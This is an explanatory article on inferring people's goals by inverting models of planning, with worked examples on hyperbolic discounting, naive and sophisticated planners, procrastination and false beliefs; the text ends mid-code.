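# Inferring goals from people who discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs and plan imperfectly

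## How goals are inferred by inverting a model of planning

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they did. Economists face this problem when they estimate preferences from purchases, psychologists when they study how people infer each other's intentions, and engineers when they build recommender systems that have little data besides past clicks. Some AI safety researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have proposed that machines should learn human values this way, as Steinhardt and Evans recount in an Alignment Forum post on the method's pitfalls.

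Someone's actions alone do not show what they want. Suppose a man walks past a noodle shop and goes into a doughnut shop. He might like doughnuts best, he might have thought the noodle shop was shut, or he might have left home meaning to eat a salad and given in at the door. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs a *behavioural model*, an account of how the wants of the person being observed, the *demonstrator*, lead to actions. In *inverse planning*, the observer runs this model backwards to work out which goals would have made the observed actions likely.

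Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare goal inference to vision. A viewer has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of computing an image from a scene, as computer graphics does. Inferring goals and recovering scenes are both ill-posed because many causes fit the same data, so the observer has to rely on assumptions beyond the data.

### Planning forwards

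The usual formal setting is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states (possible situations), a set of actions, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the planner's action. It also has a *reward function* U, which gives a number for how much the planner values taking a given action in a given state. Economists tend to call this "utility". "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the planner got there.

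*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, uses a running example about Bob, who leaves work hungry. The states are squares on a street grid and the actions are moves between them. In one version, Bob gets a utility of 1 from a doughnut shop, 2 from a noodle shop and 3 from a vegetarian restaurant, and each move subtracts 0.1 from his utility. A solution to his problem is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Unlike an everyday plan, a policy covers even the squares Bob doesn't intend to visit.

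The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the planner can expect afterwards:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + the average of EU(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the planner will take there. The definition is recursive, because the value of acting now depends on later choices, which depend on choices later still. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest EU. Real people don't, so most behavioural models use *softmax choice*:

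C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

C(a; s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and α sets how reliably the planner picks the better option. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows without limit the planner becomes a perfect maximiser.

In another of the book's examples, Tom chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for an average of 3.2. The French restaurant is more consistent, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and averages 5.3. Given this gap of 2.1, Tom chooses the French restaurant about 89% of the time when α = 1, but only 55% of the time when α = 0.1.

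The noise also affects planning. Suppose a planner starts at 0 on a number line, can step left, step right or stay put, and has just enough time to reach 3, the only place it can earn a reward of 1. If α is 100, the planner almost always steps right. If α is 1, the probability that its first step is to the right is only about 0.40, compared with 0.33 by pure chance. The planner correctly expects to make mistakes on later steps, so a first step to the right has little expected value.

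Softmax errors are random, and they are rare where they would greatly reduce utility. The book illustrates this with a hiker, Alice, whose short route to a peak runs along the top of a steep hill. A softmax hiker wanders inefficiently where this loses little utility, but seldom steps off the edge. This pattern describes much human carelessness fairly well, but it causes trouble in the smoker example below.

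### From actions back to goals

Bayesian inverse planning takes three steps. The observer begins with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate goal before seeing anything. For each goal the observer then solves the planning problem and reads off the *likelihood*, the probability that a planner with that goal would have done what the demonstrator did. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal in light of the actions:

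P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose α = 1 and a walker is heading for either A, on the left, or B, on the right. The observer thinks both goals are equally likely. A step left is worth 1 more than a step right if the goal is A, and 1 less if it is B. The walker steps left.

- Under goal A, the probability of that step is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73.
- Under goal B, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27.
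- The priors are equal, so the posterior for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

Each further step left multiplies the odds on A by e, or about 2.7. After three steps the odds are 20 to 1 and the posterior is 0.95. A step right would divide the odds by the same factor.

How fast the observer becomes confident depends on α and the prior, neither of which anyone has observed. With α = 0.1, the same three steps raise the probability of A only to 0.57, because a walker that erratic could easily drift left by accident. With α = 2, they raise it to 0.998. An observer who started by giving A a probability of 0.1 would end, at α = 1, with 0.69.

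In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem for a demonstrator who behaves optimally, and machine learning researchers still call it inverse reinforcement learning. They found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The Bayesian version keeps every reward function that fits the behaviour and assigns a probability to each.

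In cognitive science, the idea served as a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had set it out in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and in the 2009 paper they tested it on 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool. The volunteers watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through a small maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. Their confidence grew as the path lengthened, much as in the arithmetic above. When the wall in the maze had a gap and the alien walked round the wall anyway, people gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap would have made quicker to reach, and so did the model. The model closely matched people's judgements about goals in these very simple scenes, but that doesn't establish that such judgements are correct in more complicated ones.

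The same paper has an example relevant to human failings. A woman walking down the street suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. If the observer's model allows only a single fixed goal, the only available explanation is that she is erratic, which the model represents as a low α. Baker and colleagues then widened the model so that it could explain her turn as something other than noise. One version let goals change along the way, so she could have changed her mind. Another allowed errands on the way to the final goal, so perhaps she had just posted a letter. In the online-judgement experiment, the version with changeable goals matched the volunteers' judgements best.

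### Why random error misreads the smoker

The online book describes Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings will be like.

An observer who assumes softmax choice will infer the wrong goal for Fred and grow more confident in it with more data. Suppose the two hypotheses are that Fred values smoking over abstaining by 1 each day, or abstaining over smoking by 1, with α = 1 as before. Each daily cigarette multiplies the odds on "wants to smoke" by 2.7, so after a month they are about ten trillion to one.

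If the observer assumes that Fred wants to abstain, supposing that he chooses very noisily does not explain his smoking well. Even at α = 0, the noise level that makes his record most likely under this assumption, Fred decides by tossing a coin, and thirty cigarettes in thirty days have a probability of about one in a billion. A Fred who wants to smoke and chooses reliably would produce the same record almost every time. Random error describes Fred's mistake poorly because the mistake is predictable. A low α would also suggest that he behaves erratically in the rest of his life, but he may be punctual and excellent at chess.

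False belief is a strained explanation for Fred's smoking and later regret, as the book notes in a footnote. Fred would have to believe, for a few minutes at a time, that smoking is good for him, and regret it once the belief faded. But a rational change of belief needs some observation to prompt it, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him evidence about the world.

People like Fred smoke, but they also buy nicotine patches and throw away full packets. An observer who concludes from the smoking that Fred wants to smoke has to dismiss those other actions as noise, because a contented smoker would have no reason for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a similar smoker to illustrate that a model can forecast the next cigarette very well and still misidentify what the person values. Testing only the model's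 forecasts would not reveal this error.

The book's other examples include people who always plan to finish an assignment early but always finish it just before the deadline, and people who forget random passwords. It loosely divides such failings into cognitive *bounds* and cognitive *biases*. Bounds come from limited time and memory, and affect any planner, human or machine, on a large enough problem. Biases are errors on problems that a simple computer could easily solve. The two groups can overlap, since a bias may be a shortcut that evolved to cope with a bound. Both affect goal inference in the same way, by making behaviour depart from the optimum in a consistent direction.

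### Describing the demonstrator by more than a reward

The remedy is to do for temptation and ignorance what Baker and colleagues did for changes of mind, and write them into the model as possible explanations. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), Evans built such models for demonstrators with false beliefs and unstable preferences over time. The online book extends them to short-sighted planning and describes a demonstrator by six parameters:

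θ = ⟨U, α, b₀, k, ν, C⟩

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | the reward function, which the observer is after |
| α | the softmax noise parameter |
| b₀ | the demonstrator's initial belief about what state the world is in |
| k | the discount constant: how steeply rewards lose value with delay |
| ν | whether the demonstrator is naive or sophisticated, that is, fails to foresee or correctly foresees their own changes of preference |
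| C | the planning cut-off: how many steps ahead the demonstrator looks |

The observer puts a prior on the whole bundle and infers all of it together:

P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C)

The product runs over the recorded actions. Each factor is the softmax probability that a demonstrator with these parameters, in state sᵢ and holding belief bᵢ, would take action aᵢ. The demonstrator's beliefs change over time, so the observer starts from b₀ and updates it with each of the demonstrator's observations to get b₁, b₂ and so on. The record therefore has to include what the demonstrator saw as well as what they did. An observer who wants only the reward function sums the posterior over all settings of the other parameters.

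The wider model still includes a flawless planner, for whom k is zero, C is infinite and b₀ matches the truth. Using it therefore doesn't require assuming that anyone is irrational, and a demonstrator who behaves optimally can still be judged optimal. For Fred, it adds a hypothesis the softmax observer lacked, that he wants to quit but reliably gives in when a cigarette is close at hand. If that hypothesis predicts each cigarette about as well as "wants to smoke" does, a month of smoking barely changes the odds between the two. The patches and the discarded packets can then count as evidence that he wants to quit. However, the observer will often, and rightly, end up less certain than before.

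The modeller lists the failings in θ by hand, and this list is called a *bias catalogue*. Any failing outside it has to be modelled as noise or as an odd preference, so the model is misspecified for people who have that failing. The list can differ between papers. In 2016, for instance, Evans and colleagues left out the planning cut-off. They gave each demonstrator a reward function, a noise level, a belief, a discount constant and a type. The type determined whether the demonstrator discounted and, if so, whether naively. They compared the resulting inferences with those of human judges in a set of restaurant stories.

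### The planner as a program

A catalogue is easiest to write down as a program. Evans and his co-authors use WebPPL, a small language in which a program can make random choices and the software works out the probabilities of the results. Stripped to its outline, a planner without biases needs two functions:

```
choose(state):
    for every available action:
        weight = exp(alpha * worth(state, action))
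    pick an action in proportion to its weight

worth(state, action):
    total = reward(state, action)
    if there is more to come:
        imagine the next state
        imagine the next action, using choose(next state)
        add the average worth of what follows
    return total
```

Each function calls the other. To decide what to do now, the planner simulates its own later decisions, and each simulated decision contains further simulations, until the episode ends or time runs out. This is the recursive formula for expected utility (EU) in another notation.

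The format is useful because it separates the imagined future from the real one. The two match for an ideal planner, but most of the failings in the catalogue make them differ, and each takes a small edit to the program. A planner with a false belief imagines the next state from a wrong starting point. A short-sighted planner stops imagining after C steps. For a hyperbolic discounter, the reward line shrinks with delay, and naive and sophisticated discounters differ in which delay the program passes to the imagined future self. The observer's part of the program doesn't change. It draws a θ from the prior, builds that planner and scores the recorded actions by their probability under it.

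This inference takes a lot of computation. A naive recursion branches at every step, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Storing each result for reuse makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the episode, but the observer must still solve the whole planning problem for every candidate θ. One inference program in the book considers eight reward values, five noise levels and five discount constants, so it must solve 200 planning problems for a task with only two real options a day. Evans and colleagues likewise limited themselves to a coarse grid of parameter values and small street maps.

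Researchers still use the recipe with little change. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) combines a prior over goals, belief updates, softmax choice and Bayes' rule. It applies the softmax to the estimated cost of a plan, so plans with lower estimated costs are more likely. Others use the recipe to study the planner's limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) aims to infer the parameters of resource-limited planning, whereas most earlier work inferred goals, beliefs or preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds selective attention to the limits studied. It tests its method on simulated drivers whose attention follows three heuristics of varying strength. The method reliably recovered the true strengths across 215 settings, with 80 simulated drives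 for each. The traffic scenes came from real recordings, but the drivers' behaviour came from the same model that the method inverted.

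## Planners who discount hyperbolically and change their minds

Two of the six parameters in θ, the discount constant k and the naive-or-sophisticated setting ν, are included to model people like Fred, who make a plan and later drop it without having learned anything new.

### Why preferences reverse

Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward at delay d has the weight 1/(1+kd). In an example from Evans and colleagues, with k = 1 and delays in days, someone chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The $100 counts in full and the $110 counts as 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. But when day 30 arrives, the person faces the original choice and takes the $100. Discounting with k = 1 per day is very steep, but any k above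 0.1 gives the same reversal.

The reversal happens because, for this person, an extra day of waiting halves a reward's value if that day is today, but reduces it by only about 3% if that day is a month away. *Exponential discounting*, the standard assumption in economics, gives a reward at delay d the weight γ^d, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so each extra day reduces the reward's value by the same fraction.

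Preferences stay consistent over time if and only if discounting is exponential, a result that Skalse and Abate (2025) credit to Strotz (1955) in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. To see the "only if" part, suppose a reward keeps 50% of its value over an extra day at one delay and 97% at another. A person choosing between $100 and $110 a day later then prefers the $100 at the first delay and the $110 at the second, because the ratio of the rewards (0.91) lies between those two fractions. Whenever the fractions differ, some pair of rewards has a ratio between them and produces the same reversal. Ruling out every reversal therefore requires the fraction to be the same at every delay, which makes the discount curve exponential.

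Economists often use a simpler curve called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It weights a reward now by 1 and a reward at any later delay d by βδ^d, with β below 1. All of the inconsistency comes from β, which reduces the weight of every delayed reward, so β measures "present bias".

### One change in the recursion

A discount curve doesn't settle what someone will do, because a plan also depends on what they expect of themselves later. Evans and colleagues handle this by adding a delay d to the recursion for expected utility:

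EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

Here d is how far ahead of the present the imagined action lies. It is 0 for the action the planner really takes now, and it goes up by 1 with each step into the imagined future. What remains is to say how the planner imagines its next action, a′:

- A *naive* planner draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1).
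- A *sophisticated* planner draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

In the program from the previous section, this is a change to one argument:

```
worth(state, action, delay):
    total = reward(state, action) / (1 + k * delay)
    if there is more to come:
        imagine the next state
        imagine the next action:
            naive:          choose(next state, delay + 1)
            sophisticated:  choose(next state, 0)
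        add the average worth of what follows, at delay + 1
    return total
```

Both planners value the imagined action from today's standpoint, at delay d + 1. The naive planner assumes its future self will choose that action with today's priorities, while the sophisticated planner assumes its future self will treat that moment as the present. Only the sophisticated planner therefore predicts its own behaviour correctly. On Evans and colleagues' restaurant map, for instance, a naive walker heads for the vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

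Economists draw the same distinction. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin compared both types with a time-consistent person. A set of lecture slides, *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), describes their naive type as someone who wrongly believes that they will discount exponentially from the next period on. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, this matches Evans and colleagues' definition, because only the present gets extra weight. With a true hyperbola, the two definitions differ slightly, because the way a person weighs later dates today isn't exponential either. People can also foresee a temptation but underestimate its strength, which economists call partial naivety. The catalogue's ν has only two values, so it can't represent this case.

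Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, which picks the best plan as judged at the start and carries it out even if its preferences later change. In the recursion, it never resets d to 0, so at step t it still discounts rewards by their delay from the start. A resolute planner may therefore act differently in the same state depending on when it gets there. If discounting is exponential, all three planners act the same way, which is optimal.

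Hyperbolic discounting creates two technical problems. First, the weights 1/(1+kt) add up to infinity, so a task that never ends could have infinite value. Skalse and Abate therefore mostly consider tasks that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps, and they prove that all three kinds of planner exist in every such task. Second, sophisticated planning can have several solutions, because the best action now may depend on how a later self breaks a tie. Skalse and Abate get a single solution by having the planner choose among tied actions with equal probability.

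### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the three planners with an example. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. If they buy it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they then enjoy the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t).

From the start, the whole plan is worth

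−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

Once the person has bought the membership, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

The best plan at the start therefore includes a step that the person won't want to take when it comes.

| Planner | Expects to | Does | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | exercise | buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits | 13 |
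| Naive | exercise | buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | go home if it buys | goes home without buying | 0 |

The naive planner does worst because it pays the fee and gets nothing. The sophisticated planner saves the fee but also misses the benefits. At the start, it would pay up to 1 to guarantee that it exercises, for example by leaving a deposit with a friend. A consistent or naive planner would see no use for such a device, so paying for one is good evidence of sophistication. If no such device is available, the sophisticated planner looks just like someone who doesn't care about fitness.

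Suppose an observer sees someone buy a gym membership and then go home instead of exercising, and assumes that the person has consistent preferences and makes no mistakes. The observer will infer that exercising wasn't worth it to this person. A consistent planner would have known this before buying the membership, so the observer has to conclude that the person values having a membership for its own sake.

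If the observer knows that the fee is a cost of 1, random error is the only explanation left, and it is a poor one. If exercising appeals to the person, the probability of going home is below one half, and if it doesn't, the probability of buying the membership is below one half. So no combination of reward for exercise, exponential discount rate and softmax noise gives the whole sequence a probability above one half. To get close to one half, the observer has to suppose that the person detests exercise and is about equally likely to buy a membership or not. A naive planner with little noise produces the sequence almost every time. Ten lapsed memberships would therefore be about a thousand times more probable under the naive explanation than under random error.

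### Leaving the work to the last day

The online book by Evans and his co-authors applies the same idea to procrastination. In its example, a person has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work lowers utility by 1 and brings a reward the next day, but each day of waiting reduces that reward by 0.1. The person waits eight times, does the work at the last opportunity and collects the reward on the tenth day.

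A naive discounter can easily behave like this. Suppose the reward is 4 and k = 2. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the person waits. Waiting looks better on each of the following days too, until the last opportunity, when the work can no longer be postponed. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly more than not working at all, so the person does the work. Someone with the same reward and no discounting would have done it on the first day.

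The book compares two observers who watch this happen. One assumes that the person is optimal apart from softmax noise. The other also allows naive hyperbolic discounting, with equal prior probability on k = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Both consider eight possible rewards, from 0.5 to 8, and noise levels from α = 0.1 (almost random) to α = 1000 (almost perfect). Applying Bayes' rule to these settings gives roughly the following average estimates:

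| Seen so far | Reward, optimality assumed | Reward, discounting allowed | α, optimality assumed | α, discounting allowed | k, discounting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 4.4 | 320 | 320 | 1.5 |
| 1 day of waiting | 3.2 | 3.4 | 150 | 300 | 2.2 |
| 4 days of waiting | 1.1 | 2.9 | 390 | 460 | 2.6 |
| 8 days of waiting | 0.5 | 2.9 | 460 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 8 days of waiting, then work | 4.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 570 | 3.5 |

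(The value 1000 dominates the averages for α, so only the collapse to 0.7 means much.)

The first observer takes each day of waiting as further evidence that the person doesn't care about the task. After eight days, this observer is almost certain that the reward is 0.5, which is too small to make the work worthwhile, and puts the probability that the person will do it at the last minute at only 0.005. Most people would put it higher. The observer who allows for discounting puts it at about 0.2.

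Counting the combinations of reward and k explains the 0.2. Without noise, 16 of the 40 combinations predict eight days of waiting. In five of them, the reward is 0.5 and the person never meant to do the work. In another seven, the reward would justify the work, but the person discounts so steeply that they won't do it even at the end. In the remaining four, they do it at the last opportunity. Those four are a quarter of the 16, and noise lowers this slightly, to 0.2.

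Then the person does the work. The first observer can explain why someone who values the task passed up eight better chances to do it only by concluding that they choose nearly at random. Its estimate of the reward jumps from 0.5 to 4.8, and its estimate of α falls to 0.7. It would expect the person to start their next assignment on the first day with a probability slightly above one half. The second observer's estimate of α stays high throughout, so it hardly affects the predictions. The hypotheses this observer still finds plausible are mostly a reward of 4 with k = 2, or a reward of 6, 7 or 8 with k = 4, and under all of these the person would finish at the last minute again.

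The book designed this example to make a point, and it succeeds partly because the second observer's list of possible failings includes the right one. Even then, the observer can't tell a reward of 6 from a reward of 8. The example also allows only two explanations for late work, random error and hyperbolic discounting, though there are others.

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, studied 173 psychology students who had a 16-week semester to take part in at least seven hours of experiments. Some students finished early, some worked steadily and some left most of it to the end. In simulations, several mechanisms could produce late work, including one that involves no inconsistency. If the reward comes only at the end of the semester, working earlier doesn't bring it forward, so an exponential discounter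 does best to put off the effort. In the book's version, the reward comes a day after the work, so an exponential discounter either starts at once or never does.

A second mechanism was inconsistent planning, which Chebolu and Dayan modelled by discounting effort more steeply than reward. Their simulated student first plans to begin in week 2, decides in week 2 to begin in week 4, and keeps postponing until the deadline. A third mechanism was waiting for an interesting study to come up. The comparison with the students' records was qualitative, so it shows that these explanations are plausible but not how many students each one fits. Still, an observer that considers only hyperbolic discounting as an explanation for delay would probably infer it too often.

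### Which self's preferences count

An observer who has inferred U and k still has to decide what to call the person's goal. The usual answer is U without the discounting, so that Fred "really" wants to quit and the gym member "really" wants to exercise. This is a value judgement that more data on behaviour can't settle. Two people could agree on every parameter in θ and still disagree about whether to encourage the gym member at the door or leave them alone. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences change over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

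There is a reasonable case for siding with the earlier self, who made the plan. People often hold the long-term view for most of the day and lose it only when the temptation is close. They spend money to stick to it, as Fred does with his patches, and they tend to return to it afterwards and regret the lapse. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interests, suggests that correcting such inconsistencies could be a useful part of an adviser's role.

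On the other hand, the earlier self doesn't have to do the exercise. In the gym example, the earlier self counts an effort of 16 as only 8, and that isn't obviously the more accurate view. Regret can also favour the impulsive self. Keynes is supposed to have said at the end of his life that he wished he had drunk more champagne.

The undiscounted total may not match what the earlier self wants either. If the gym fee rises from 1 to 3, the plan is worth −3 − 8 + 10 = −1 at the start, so the person doesn't want to buy a membership. Someone who already had one still wouldn't want to exercise. But the undiscounted total is +11, so a helper who maximised it would push the person into a plan that they reject both at the start and at the gym.

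A defender of the undiscounted total, U, can reply that the person would have accepted the plan a day earlier, when its discounted value was −3/2 − 16/3 + 30/4 = +0.67. A hyperbola flattens out with distance, so someone looking far enough ahead gives nearly equal weight to consecutive days and ranks plans by their undiscounted totals. U therefore describes what the person prefers well in advance, which gives it some claim to be a considered judgement, not swayed by what is immediate. But it is still the preference from one particular distance, and someone has to decide that it should take priority over preferences held at other times.

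One alternative is to let the person decide what counts as a bias. *Learning meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes modelling the true reward as the reward revealed by behaviour minus a bias term, which includes something only if the person agrees that it is a bias. Fred would call his smoking a bias, but someone who enjoys long lunches might not say the same of them. The post admits that it isn't clear how to weigh such higher-order preferences against ordinary ones. People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. Someone might disown their drinking in the morning and defend it in the evening, and the observer would again have to choose between selves.

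None of this counts against inferring k. An observer who assumes the planner is time-consistent has to fit the conflict between the planner's selves into a single reward function, and so favors one self over another without noticing. Estimating U and k separately at least lets the observer show where the selves disagree and leave the decision to someone else.

### Whether discounting is the real cause

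The other challenge is that people may choose hyperbolically without having hyperbolic preferences. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe people who care about the future as much as the present but still act like naive hyperbolic discounters because they can't foresee it clearly.

In their model, a person estimates how good a future event will be by imagining it. This gives the true value plus some noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The person also has a prior for events of this kind, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². A good Bayesian combines the two, relying less on imagination the noisier it is:

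estimate = μ + D(t) × (imagined value − μ)

D(t) = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σ²t) = 1 / (1 + ct), where c = σ²/σᵤ²

Here σ² is the noise variance at a delay of one period. If μ is zero, the person's average estimate of an event worth u is u/(1 + ct), which is the hyperbolic formula with c in place of k. With c = 0.1, an event ten periods away counts for half its value, although the person doesn't discount at all.

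These people also reverse their preferences, because they see an event more clearly as it approaches. Gabaix and Laibson compare them to a driver who thinks a pothole ahead is small, finds out too late that it is large, and hits it. Hitting the pothole doesn't mean that the driver was indifferent to the future.

If this account is right, the dispute over selves largely disappears. The undiscounted total is what the person would choose if they could foresee everything, so it is right to call it their goal. An observer whose catalogue includes hyperbolic discounting might then recover U correctly but be wrong about the cause.

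Inferring the wrong cause still matters for other reasons. An observer who treats k as a stable trait will expect it to carry over from one area of life to another, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's c should fall with experience and with time to think. They cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount by 10% per second in an unfamiliar computer task and by very little in a similar task resembling foraging. The best way to help also differs, because these people would benefit from better information but not from leaving a deposit with a friend. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a programme that explained the benefits of claiming US Social Security later, after which early retirement fell by four percentage points.

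The two accounts also make different predictions when μ isn't zero. Suppose that restaurant meals are usually worth 10 to someone, and a distant one will be worth 4. With D(t) = 0.5, a hyperbolic discounter values it at 2. Someone with poor foresight values it at 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = 7, because they expect it to be like other meals. An observer who applied the hyperbolic formula to the person with poor foresight would overestimate how much they like the restaurant.

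In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested experimentally whether difficulty causes the hyperbolic pattern. In standard questions, people said how much money at an earlier date they would accept in place of a payment up to seven years away. A matching set of questions involved no delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, for example, participants valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, with the result paid immediately. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31, and any other answer loses money.

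People made the same pattern of errors whether or not the questions involved delays. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times, much as a hyperbolic discounter does with short and long delays. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic curve to the questions without delays gave β = 0.85, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of present bias. Among 500 people who answered both sets of questions, the correlation between the two sets was 0.34. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers described amounts and delays with complicated expressions, and nearly disappeared among people who felt sure of their choices. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), an earlier version of the work, attributed 85% of the decline in impatience with delay to errors in valuation.

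This is strong evidence that much of the hyperbolic curve in money experiments comes from difficult arithmetic. It is weaker evidence against the catalogue entry, which is mainly about the reversal. Experimenters can test for the reversal more directly by delaying both payments equally, as in the $100 and $110 example, and seeing whether people become more patient. Enke and colleagues found that people became considerably more patient. The effect was unrelated to how unsure people were, didn't grow when the questions became harder, and was absent from the questions without delays. So some present bias seems to be real, even for money.

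An observer should therefore be wary of estimating k from choices about delayed payments and applying it to cigarettes or exercise, since much of it may reflect how hard the arithmetic was. Fred, however, knows from long experience what smoking and its cravings are like, so poor foresight and difficult arithmetic explain little of what he does. He also throws away full packets, which makes sense if he expects to be tempted, but Gabaix and Laibson's patient, short-sighted planner would have no reason to do so.

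## False beliefs about the state of the world

Some people carry out a good plan based on wrong information, unlike Fred and the gym member, who know the relevant facts and still abandon their plans. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes Harold, who walks to the campus library one Sunday morning and finds it locked because it is closed on Sundays. The natural explanation is that he wanted a book and thought the library was open.

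There are other explanations for Harold's walk to the closed library. He may be almost sure it's closed but need a book so badly that he'll cross the campus in case it's open. If he's carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. To weigh these explanations, the observer needs a model of what Harold believes as well as what he wants.

### Planning on a belief state

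A *belief state* b gives a probability b(s) to every state s that the world might be in. Suppose Harold starts out 90% sure that the library is open. On the way he notices that its windows are dark, which he would expect with probability 0.1 if it were open and 0.8 if it were shut. He updates his belief on this observation, o, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) ∝ p(o | s) × b(s)

This gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for open and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for shut, so he now thinks the library is open with probability 0.09/0.17 = 0.53. If the book is worth 10 to him and the effort of walking the rest of the way subtracts 2, carrying on is worth 0.53 × 10 − 2 = 3.3, so he carries on. His reasoning is correct, but his belief is wrong because he started with a poor prior and has not yet seen enough evidence to correct it.

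The general version puts b where the earlier recursion had the true state:

EU(b, a) = the average, over states s drawn from b, of [U(s, a) + EU(b′, a′)]

Here b′ is the belief the planner would hold after the next observation. Planning problems of this kind are called *partially observable* Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Because the planner imagines how its belief will change, it will sometimes go and look at something without the modeller having to add curiosity as a separate goal.

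The formula also shows why an observer can infer little about belief or desire separately from one action. If the whole walk subtracts 2 from his utility, Harold sets off whenever the value of the book times his probability that the library is open exceeds 2. He will go if he values the book at 4 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the library is open, or if he values it at 30 and thinks the chance is 10%. Baker and colleagues point out that context helps distinguish these explanations. The second is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, because few people expect a library to be open at midnight.

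### Replaying what the demonstrator believed

Now suppose that the observer knows the library is shut but doesn't know whether Harold knows this. Harold wants to go either to the library or to a café in the other direction, and he believes either that the library is open or that it is shut. His goal is independent of his belief, and each goal and each belief has probability ½. He steps towards the library with probability 0.9 if he wants to go there and thinks it is open, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

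| Harold | Prior | Probability of a step towards the library | Posterior if he takes it | Posterior if he walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants the library, thinks it open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| wants the library, thinks it shut | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| wants the café, thinks the library open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| wants the café, thinks the library shut | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

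Adding the first two rows gives the probability that he wants the library. It rises from 0.50 to 0.83 if he steps towards the library and falls to 0.36 if he walks away. It doesn't fall further because someone who wants the library but thinks it's shut would walk away too.

An observer who assumes that Harold knows the library is shut can use only the second and fourth rows. The step has the same probability in both, so this observer's estimate stays at 0.50 however many steps Harold takes. The other observer's estimate reaches 0.98 after two steps.

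The inferences about belief and desire depend on each other. If a friend mentions that Harold read the opening hours that morning, we can rule out the rows in which he thinks the library is open, and the probability falls from 0.83 back to 0.50.

Suppose instead that Harold takes his step, sees a "closed" notice and turns round. The observer has to account for the change in Harold's belief when he sees the notice. Harold now thinks the library is shut, so he turns round with probability 0.9 whatever he wants, and the observer's estimate stays at 0.83. An observer who assumed that Harold still held his initial belief would count the turn as evidence against the library, and would end up at exactly 0.50.

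The observer therefore replays Harold's beliefs alongside his actions:

```
for every goal and every starting belief b:
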